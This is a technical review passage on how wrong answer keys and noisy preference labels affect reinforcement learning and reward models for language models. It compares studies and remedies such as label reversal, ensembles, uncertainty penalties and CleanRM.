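Zhu and Kang started from an existing dataset of supposedly wrong answers. They inspected 20 by hand and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent expression. They then asked GPT-5 Pro for every valid answer to each problem, used rules to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists, and had GPT-5 judge whether any of the remaining ones were equivalent to a valid answer. This removed 16.4% of the data. In a final sample of 100, they found no mistakes by the judge, which puts its error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

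When every answer key was wrong, the trained model scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained with clean keys. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Averaged over five benchmarks, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%.

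Using random integers as keys did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its accuracy before training. A random key rarely matches any response, so most groups produce no update. But when exactly one of 16 responses matches, it gets a normalised reward of 3.9, which may have taught the policy to guess.

Zhu and Kang also studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 examples. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. The harm therefore extends beyond artificial keys and small models.

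Rahman and colleagues found that the effect of wrong answer keys varied widely between models and tasks. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science when up to 70% of the keys were wrong. Llama models got worse on the same subjects once 50% of the keys were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph puzzles.

### How much the methods explain

Right answers among the "wrong" keys explain only a little of the disagreement. Rahman and colleagues used answers that their rule-based checker scored as zero, so some of their wrong keys were probably right. If the share was 16.4%, as in Zhu and Kang's data, a nominal 30% of wrong keys was really 25%, and a nominal 70% was 59%. Linear interpolation between Zhu and Kang's losses at 10% and 100% suggests that this changes the loss by about half a point at 30% and one point at 70%. The true share is unknown. Picking the most frequent rejected answer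 could raise it, because a right answer in an unusual format may be common.

In a second task, Xu and colleagues trained a model to locate an item on a screen. Each wrong label was a random box that didn't overlap the correct one, so none could be correct by accident. Accuracy was 70.6% before training. After training, it was 82.2% with clean labels, 81.8% with 20% wrong, 76.2% with 50% wrong and 71.0% with 100% wrong. Losses can therefore be small at low error rates even when none of the labels counted as wrong are actually right. However, random boxes probably do less harm than wrong answers the model already favours.

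Much of the disagreement at low rates is about what counts as a loss. By the same straight-line estimate, Zhu and Kang's loss at 30% wrong keys is about 3 points. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, training on just eight correctly keyed problems raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on MATH-500 by 29.7 points. Compared with a gain of that size, a result 3 points lower can reasonably be called "close". A model can improve on its untrained version and still fall short of clean training. At 70% wrong keys, Rahman and colleagues emphasise Qwen's improvement, while Zhu and Kang emphasise the shortfall.

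Gupta and Joshi reconcile Zhu and Kang's result with more optimistic ones, such as that of Plesner and colleagues, by distinguishing random flips from wrong keys that match the model's own mistakes. This distinction doesn't explain the result of Rahman and colleagues, who also used the model's own mistakes. But Zhu and Kang's wrong keys were probably easier for the policy to match. Their policy earned 149% more reward on wrong keys than on clean ones, while in most of Rahman and colleagues' experiments more wrong keys meant less reward. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts, so the right answer was often a likely alternative to the wrong key.

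The choice of model doesn't explain why Zhu and Kang found more harm, since Qwen models on mathematics were among the most robust in Rahman and colleagues' tests. Zhu and Kang's higher learning rate and lack of a KL penalty may have let wrong answer keys change the policy more. Neither group tested these factors separately, so their relative importance is uncertain.

Qwen's apparent robustness may be partly an artefact of the benchmark. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of each one, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen had probably seen many of the problems before. In another study, random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but most of the gain from random rewards disappeared on AIME 2025. Researchers still disagree about the cause. Zhu and Kang included two newer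 test sets, and Rahman and colleagues tested several subjects, so neither study relies on MATH-500 alone.

### Fast saturation and memorisation

Rahman and colleagues link poor robustness to fast saturation of the training reward. They define saturation as the first step at which the reward reaches 99% of its maximum. When trained on eight mathematics problems with correct answer keys, Llama-3.2-3B saturated after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. Llama gained 10.8 points on MATH-500, about a third as much as Qwen. Model-subject combinations that saturated faster were generally also less robust to wrong answer keys.

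The likely reason is memorisation. Llama's training reward on mathematics was almost the same whatever the share of wrong answer keys, so it fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones. In ratings by a language model, Llama's written reasoning also often failed to support its final answer, even when the answer was right. Llama's responses were more diverse than Qwen's, so lack of variety was not the problem.

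Saturation speed doesn't cleanly separate the robust cases from the fragile ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B saturated after 150 steps on graph puzzles, where Qwen was fragile, and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated after 161 steps on science, where Qwen was robust. Rahman and colleagues got stronger evidence by changing the model before reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The resulting model saturated more slowly and improved even when 70% of the answer keys were wrong. Training on the worked solutions alone wasn't enough for the model to improve at that error rate.

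Zhu and Kang's training curves also suggest memorisation. With all keys wrong, accuracy peaked at about step 200 and then declined, while with clean keys it rose until about step 600. One pass over the data takes 200 steps, so the decline began when training started to repeat the same wrong keys. The timing could be a coincidence, but it resembles how a reward model memorises wrong labels over repeated passes.

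### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Some methods use no answer key. Majority voting treats the most common answer among the policy's own responses as correct. Self-certainty rewards confidence, measured by how far the policy's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution.

Majority voting can work at first because a wrong key doesn't make every reward wrong. Suppose two of 16 responses share a wrong answer and the other 14 all give different wrong answers. The shared answer becomes the key, but the other 14 responses still correctly get 0. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the keys were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. This advantage disappears as more of the policy's responses agree. Once 14 of the 16 responses give the same wrong answer, 14 rewards are wrong.

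*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) documents this loop. Performance under majority voting improved and then fell rapidly, and the keys had been getting less accurate before the sharp drop. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong keys, which indicates that these keys caused the collapse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports that late collapse is more common with weaker starting models.

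In Rahman and colleagues' tests, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen model made lasting gains with majority voting. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems for a while but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846, it was answering 0 to unrelated questions. In one response, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams of sugar but gave 0 as its final answer, which earned the full reward because every other response also gave 0. Self-certainty eventually led to collapse in every setting, even for the specialised model on mathematics, which collapsed after about 200 steps.

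Average accuracy can hide the damage before a policy collapses. In one comparison of self-generated rewards cited by Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on single attempts stayed flat or rose. Yet across three models, the policies lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learned to solve only another 0.7%.

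## Telling the causes apart and reducing the harm

When a policy stops improving or gets worse as the label budget grows, the cause may be random annotator errors, systematic annotator errors, memorisation or too much optimisation. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

### A diagnostic experiment

A developer can tell the causes apart by keeping the annotator and the policy settings fixed and varying only the labels and the random seeds. One suitable design has these parts:

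- Three label budgets, such as 2,500, 10,000 and 40,000. Doubling the budget may bring too small a gain to detect, so the steps need to be larger.
- Two ways to spend each budget: one label on every comparison, or three labels on a third as many comparisons, with the order of the two outputs shuffled each time.
- Ten reward models per setting, each trained on a fresh sample of labels, and five policies per reward model.
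- About 1,000 comparisons with trusted labels, which the developer uses only for measurement. Half should compare outputs of the trained policies, because some errors appear only there.

The full design needs 300 policies, but a developer with less computing power could replace most of them with best-of-N sampling. The trusted set costs at least $1,000, at Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label. If two reward models disagree on 10% of the trusted comparisons, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is 1 percentage point, so a gap of less than about 2 points could be chance.

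Training several policies on each reward model helps show how much of the variance in returns comes from the labels. Suppose each of ten reward models is used to train five policies. Policies trained on the same reward model have returns with a variance of 50, and the average returns for the ten reward models have a variance of 30. Policy training alone would give these averages a variance of 50/5 = 10, so the remaining 20 comes from differences between the reward models. Training some reward models on the same labels with new seeds would show how much of that 20 is due to the labels.

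Repeat labels also help to separate random from systematic error. If the annotator flips its usual answer with probability e on every pair, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 18% therefore implies e = 0.1. Suppose that single labels also disagree with the trusted ones on 22% of pairs. If s is the share of pairs on which the annotator's usual answer is wrong, then

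0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.22

which gives s = 0.15. Even unlimited repeat labels would leave 15% of the pairs wrong. The calculation assumes the same flip rate on every pair, whereas real annotators usually vary more on close ones.

| Cause | What the reward models show | What changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | The annotator often gives different answers to the same question | Repeat labels raise agreement with the trusted labels |
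| Systematic error | As labels are added, agreement with the annotator's fresh labels rises while agreement with the trusted labels stalls or falls | Repeat labels make little difference |
| Memorisation | Agreement is much higher on training labels than on fresh ones, and retrained models disagree | Early stopping or a penalty on large weights raises agreement with fresh labels |
| Excess optimisation pressure | Agreement with the trusted labels holds steady or rises, but the policy's true reward falls | Comparing policies at the same KL divergence removes the loss |

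A reward model that is too small can also stop improving on the trusted labels, but then its agreement with the annotator stops improving too. Several signs may appear together, because an annotator can make both kinds of error and a network can memorise the random ones.

The comparison at equal KL divergence is needed because more labels often spread the scores out, which moves the policy further at the same λ. If a policy trained with the large budget is worse at the usual λ but not at equal KL divergence, the extra labels have not damaged the reward model in the range that both policies reach. In that case, the developer can raise λ, stop policy training sooner or normalise the rewards. If the policy is also worse at equal KL divergence, the reward model itself has become worse on the outputs that matter for policy training.

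### Softening and reversing labels

Label smoothing, which Bai and colleagues used in STAR, replaces labels of 1 and 0 with less extreme ones, such as 0.95 and 0.05. It limits the damage from memorisation, but a smoothed wrong label still trains the reward model to score the wrong output higher.

Smoothing every label equally may help very little when many labels are wrong at random. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reversed 30% of a program's labels at random and trained simulated robots with several remedies, all built on PEBBLE, an earlier method with no protection against wrong labels. The table gives average returns for the two walking tasks and success rates for the two manipulation tasks, over five runs each.

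| Method | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| With label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping up to 30% of labels, those with the highest loss | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

The level of smoothing helps explain the result. Cheng and colleagues used labels of 0.95 and 0.05, which limit the reward gap for one pair to 2.9. A reward model that averages properly over labels with 30% flips has gaps of at most 0.85, so this smoothing has an effect only where the network is memorising.

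A more selective approach changes only the labels that look wrong. In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same human comparisons from HH-RLHF, in different random orders. For each pair, they subtracted the score of the output labelled worse from the score of the output labelled better, then averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average gave the output labelled worse a higher score, even though they had trained on that label.

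One such pair consisted of two responses to a question about how to study for a test. "That's a tough one" was labelled better than a paragraph of sensible advice, and the average gap was −5.86. To check this measure, the researchers sorted held-out pairs by their average gap and compared the original labels with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero and 16.4% of those with the lowest. Reversing the labels in the last group would therefore raise agreement to 83.6%.

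A reward model trained only on the fifth of the data with the lowest gaps did worse than chance on held-out labels. When the researchers reversed those labels, a model trained on them did about as well as one trained on ordinary data. They also replaced every label with σ(average gap), the ten models' combined estimate of the probability that the label is right. This lowers the label on the study question from 1 to 0.003. A pair with an average gap of 0.0027 gets a label of 0.50, so training no longer pushes its two scores apart.

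When trained on the full dataset without these changes, the reward model became less accurate after about 4,500 steps. With reversed or softened labels, its accuracy stayed stable. Ordinary training reached a higher peak accuracy than these methods on the original held-out labels, but not on the held-out labels that GPT-4 had checked. The researchers conclude that the higher peak came from fitting noise. However, purely random errors in held-out labels are unpredictable, so a model can't gain accuracy by learning them. The higher peak suggests that some human labeling errors followed a pattern, or that GPT-4 had biases of its own.

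The changes also improved the policies. On 100 prompts that tested harmlessness, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the policy trained with reversed labels in 66 cases and the ordinary policy in 10. On helpfulness, each won 20 cases and the other 60 were ties. All the reward models started from Llama-2-7B, and models from the GPT-4 family both checked the labels and judged the policies.

Reversing labels can make the data worse when the annotator's errors are systematic. Suppose an annotator is wrong on 90 of 100 pairs of one recognisable kind. Ten reward models trained on its labels would all learn the wrong rule, and the 10 correct labels would look like mistakes. Reversing those 10 would make all 100 labels wrong.

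### Filtering labels during training

RIME applies the same idea while the policy is still learning. The reward model predicts the probability of each stored label, and the method discards a label if the negative logarithm of that probability exceeds

−log ρ + 0.5ρ + a tolerance

where ρ is the highest loss among the labels that the method trusted at the last update. If ρ is 0.2, the first two terms come to 1.71, so without the tolerance the method would discard any label to which the model gives a probability below 18%. The tolerance is between one and three standard deviations of the disagreement between labels and predictions. It starts high, because new behaviour can make correct labels look surprising, and shrinks during training. If the model gives a label a probability below 0.1%, RIME reverses it instead of discarding it.

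An untrained reward model's predictions can't be used to filter out wrong labels, so Cheng and colleagues first train the model to predict a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states. With 30% of labels wrong, removing only this warm start reduced the return on the two-legged walking task from 741 to 457, and removing only the filter reduced it to 483.

They also doubled the label budget while keeping the error rate the same. The number of labelling rounds didn't change, so each round had twice as many labels, all on new comparisons. Standard deviations across five runs are in brackets.

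| Task | Wrong labels | Original budget | Doubled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, 500 labels | 20% | 806 (162) | 894 (80) |
| Two-legged walker, 500 labels | 30% | 493 (91) | 741 (139) |
| Four-legged walker, 2,000 labels | 20% | 400 (166) | 477 (152) |
| Four-legged walker, 2,000 labels | 30% | 117 (24) | 301 (184) |
| Button press, 10,000 labels | 20% | 92.2% (15.6) | 93.4% (13.6) |
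| Button press, 10,000 labels | 30% | 38.8% (33.8) | 80.0% (27.7) |

More labels helped in every case, and helped much more at the higher error rate. The standard deviation of the return fell in four cases and rose in two. For the four-legged walker with 30% wrong labels, the variance became about 59 times as large and the average return more than doubled. If returns are roughly normally distributed, the increase in variance is hard to attribute to chance, even with only five runs per setting. The variance and the average probably rose because nearly every run failed with 2,000 labels, while some succeeded with 4,000.

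These errors were labels flipped uniformly at random. RIME often had no advantage on the feature-dependent errors that Li and colleagues tested. The filter also keeps any wrong label that the reward model has learned to predict.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same output. If their mistakes differ, a very high score from only one of them is probably an error. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores:

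- the mean score
- the worst case, which is the lowest score
- the uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus a coefficient times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models give one output scores of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 3.5, and all give another output 1.2. The first output has the higher mean, 1.5, but its worst-case score is 0.9, and its uncertainty-weighted score is 1.0 with a coefficient of 0.5. Both conservative rules therefore choose the second output.

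Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used open models and also tried reversing 25% of the labels. A reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. The proxies had 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each ensemble contained five of them. All five trained on the same labels from 46,000 prompts and differed only in the order of the data and the starting weights of the layer that produces the score.

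With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters and best-of-12,500 sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of them were wrong. The conservative rules prevented over-optimisation in both cases. Averaging did not prevent it when labels were noisy, probably because one very high score can still raise the mean.

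With PPO, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss in gold reward. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse. An ensemble can therefore let a policy move further from its starting point before its true reward falls.

Coste and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping 25% of the labels wrong. The ensembles still helped when there was more data, so their benefit was in addition to the gain from extra labels.

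The worst-case rule works only if at least one reward model does not overrate the output. If each of five models independently has a 20% chance of overrating it, the chance that all five do is about 0.03%. If half of each model's errors come from a shared cause, that chance rises to about 10%. For models trained on the same labels, the annotator's systematic errors are one such cause, which the experiment did not include. The models can also share random errors, because all five are trained on the same reversed labels. Training each model on its own sample of labels would make these errors more independent but leave each with less data.

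### Penalising disagreement between reward models

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) use disagreement between reward models to decide how far the policy may move towards each output. They first measured this disagreement by having ten models trained on the same data score the preferred responses in four RewardBench test sets. In each set, the median variance of the ten scores per response was above 3, which is a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1.7-point gap between two responses means the higher-scoring one has about an 85% chance of being preferred.

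To rule out constant shifts between the models' scores, the researchers also measured the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses, which varied substantially too.

The ten models shared all their features, however, because the researchers trained one model, based on Google's Gemma-2B, then attached nine more output layers and trained only those. Completely separate models might disagree more. On the other hand, the nine new layers trained for only half an epoch, so some of the disagreement may reflect unfinished training. All ten models used the same labels, so the figures also exclude the part of estimation variance that comes from collecting new labels.

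The usual training objective subtracts the same multiple of log(π/π₀) from every reward, where π and π₀ are the output's probabilities under the trained and starting policies. Banerjee and colleagues instead use

r − σ² · log(π/π₀)

where r is the average score and σ² is the variance of the scores for that output. Suppose that the starting policy writes A and B equally often. A scores 1 point higher, but the variance is 4 for A and 1 for B. With the usual objective and λ = 1, the ideal policy writes A 73% of the time. With the new objective, it does so only 33% of the time. Even if the scores were equal, the policy would write B 74% of the time, because the objective favours outputs on which the reward models agree.

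The researchers measured return variance over unusually many runs, training 80 policies with each objective for each of seven combinations of policy and reward source. The new objective reduced the variance of the policies' average reward by a factor of 2.5 to 9, while the mean hardly changed. With GPT-2 as the policy and the ten reward models as the source, the variance fell from 0.076 to 0.012. The share of policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

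Some of this stability may come from a stronger penalty. Wherever σ² exceeds 1, the new objective penalises a move towards an output more than the ordinary one does. In six of the seven combinations, a language model gave each text a range of scores on a 1–100 scale, and the researchers treated the score as equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A range 20 points wide has a variance of 33, which makes the penalty 33 times as strong. Comparing the two objectives at equal KL divergence would show how much of the benefit comes from penalising some outputs more than others. One result suggests that these differences matter. When the researchers narrowed the scale to 1–10, which made σ² more uniform across outputs, the reduction in variance shrank from a factor of 4.5 to 1.8.

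None of these tests included a shared error. The theory assumes that scores are right on average, and in the six combinations with score ranges, the researchers defined the true reward as the midpoint of the range. An output that every reward model overrates by the same amount would have a low σ², so the policy could move towards it freely.

### Errors that every answer shares

Repeat labels and ensembles can't reveal an error that every answer or every model shares. Suppose that an annotator always prefers the longer summary. The labels are the same whether longer summaries really are better, or they are worse and the annotator is biased. The repeat answers, the reward models and the disagreement between those models are therefore the same too.

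The problem also arises with partial errors. Suppose that an annotator rates outputs as good or bad. It marks a good output as bad with probability μ and a bad one as good with probability ν. If p is the true probability that an output is good, the annotator marks it as good with probability

(1 − μ − ν)p + ν

A figure of 70% could mean that p is 1 and μ is 0.3, that p is 0.5 and ν is 0.4, or that p is 0.7 and the annotator makes no mistakes. Collecting more labels would make the 70% estimate more precise but would not distinguish between these explanations. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such error rates generally cannot be identified from noisy labels alone when they can vary between outputs.

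Soft labels can also be ambiguous. When several annotators split 60–40, the two outputs may be similar, or one may be better on average but people disagree strongly about it. A Bradley–Terry model represents both cases with the same small difference in reward. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each output a mean value r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much opinions of the output vary. This s is different from reward spread and estimation variance. But doubling every r and every s leaves the predicted votes unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine the scale of either.

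Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two rough ratings of single outputs, such as whether an output is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and an output passes the lower one with probability 84% and the higher one with probability 50%, its mean score must be 1 and its standard deviation about 2. The ratings fix the scale, but they come from other reward models or language models and can bring in those models' systematic errors.

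Outside labels help detect bias only if their source does not share the annotator's mistakes. Labels from a second language model may not be enough if that model also rates long answers too highly.

### Where to spend trusted labels

Trusted labels are expensive, so a developer may send the trusted labeller only the cases where the automatic annotator is uncertain. PrefVLM and ROVED (2026), two methods for preference-based agents, take this approach.

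Suppose an annotator mislabels 2,000 of 10,000 pairs. It marks 2,000 pairs as uncertain and mislabels half of them, and it makes the other 1,000 mistakes on the 8,000 pairs it is sure about. Having a person relabel the uncertain pairs removes 1,000 mistakes, while relabelling 2,000 pairs at random would remove only 400. But relabelling only the uncertain pairs leaves all the confident mistakes in place. Those mistakes may also be more harmful, since the two options in an uncertain pair are often close in value.

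A developer can guard against this by using part of the trusted budget for a random check. A sample of 500 confident pairs would contain about 62 mistakes, enough to show whether many share a feature such as length. The sample will probably miss a feature that affects only one pair in 1,000, so finding rare features takes a more targeted search. The highest-scoring outputs of a trained policy are a good place to look, because policy training makes features that the reward model overrates more common there.

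The choice of uncertainty measure also matters. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that used the same ten-model method, found that the models disagreed most about the size of the gap on pairs with very high or very low average gaps. They disagreed less on pairs in the middle, including many that were hard to judge. Selecting the pairs with the most disagreement would therefore find many labels that look clearly wrong, but also many that look clearly right. Selecting pairs with average gaps near zero would find the ambiguous ones.

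### Correcting many labels with a few clean ones

CleanRM uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the annotator is wrong on each kind of output. It works with good-or-bad ratings and has two stages. In the first, a small network reads an output and predicts its error rates μ and ν. The method then replaces the annotator's label, 1 for good and 0 for bad, with

(label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

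With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, a label of 1 becomes 1.29 and a label of 0 becomes −0.14. A truly good output gets the first value 80% of the time and the second 20% of the time, so its average is exactly 1. A truly bad output averages 0.

CleanRM learns the error rates by matching the corrected outputs with the trusted ones. Each match has a penalty, which is higher if the texts differ in meaning or the labels differ. The method finds the matching with the lowest total penalty, a calculation called optimal transport, and adjusts the predicted error rates to lower that total further. If the annotator often marks rude answers as good while the trusted labels mark similar answers as bad, raising ν for rude answers lowers the total penalty.

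In the second stage, the reward model trains on the noisy labels with a corrected loss. For an output labelled good, the loss is

((1 − ν) · loss if good − μ · loss if bad) / (1 − μ − ν)

For an output labelled bad, it is

((1 − μ) · loss if bad − ν · loss if good) / (1 − μ − ν)

If the estimated error rates are right, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on correct labels. But the correction gives each label more influence, so training needs more labels to average out the noise. When the error rates μ and ν are both 0.4, the corrected loss for a label of good is three times the loss for good minus twice the loss for bad.

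The formulas require μ + ν to be below 1 for every output, much like the condition for a checker that errs in both directions. If an annotator mislabels 90% of both the good and the bad outputs of one kind, the sum is 1.8. Trusted labels could reveal that error, but CleanRM does not allow for error rates that high.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and reversed some of the others at random, with probabilities that varied between outputs. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the clean test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

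| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One error rate for all outputs, with corrected loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM, which uses no clean labels | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| TrainRef, which uses clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Most of the improvement over ordinary training did not require clean labels. SelectiveRM, which doesn't use them, came close to TrainRef, which does, and did better than several other methods that use them. CleanRM gained more from clean labels, but its advantage depends on the measure, since at least one other method had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset.

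The improved reward models also produced safer policies. Pan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on reward models from the safety dataset. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, the safety score was 0.665 with ordinary training, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM. In a separate UltraFeedback test, the gains levelled off at about 60% of the clean labels. Extra clean labels made almost no difference when 5% of the noisy labels were wrong, but they helped noticeably at 15%.

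The tests used simulated errors, so they don't show how well CleanRM corrects a real annotator's habits. CleanRM would also need a new loss to work with comparisons. The main results don't include a reward model trained only on the clean 5%, and every method in the table started from an already trained reward model. Such a model might need few additional labels, so training on the clean ones alone could have provided some of the same gain.
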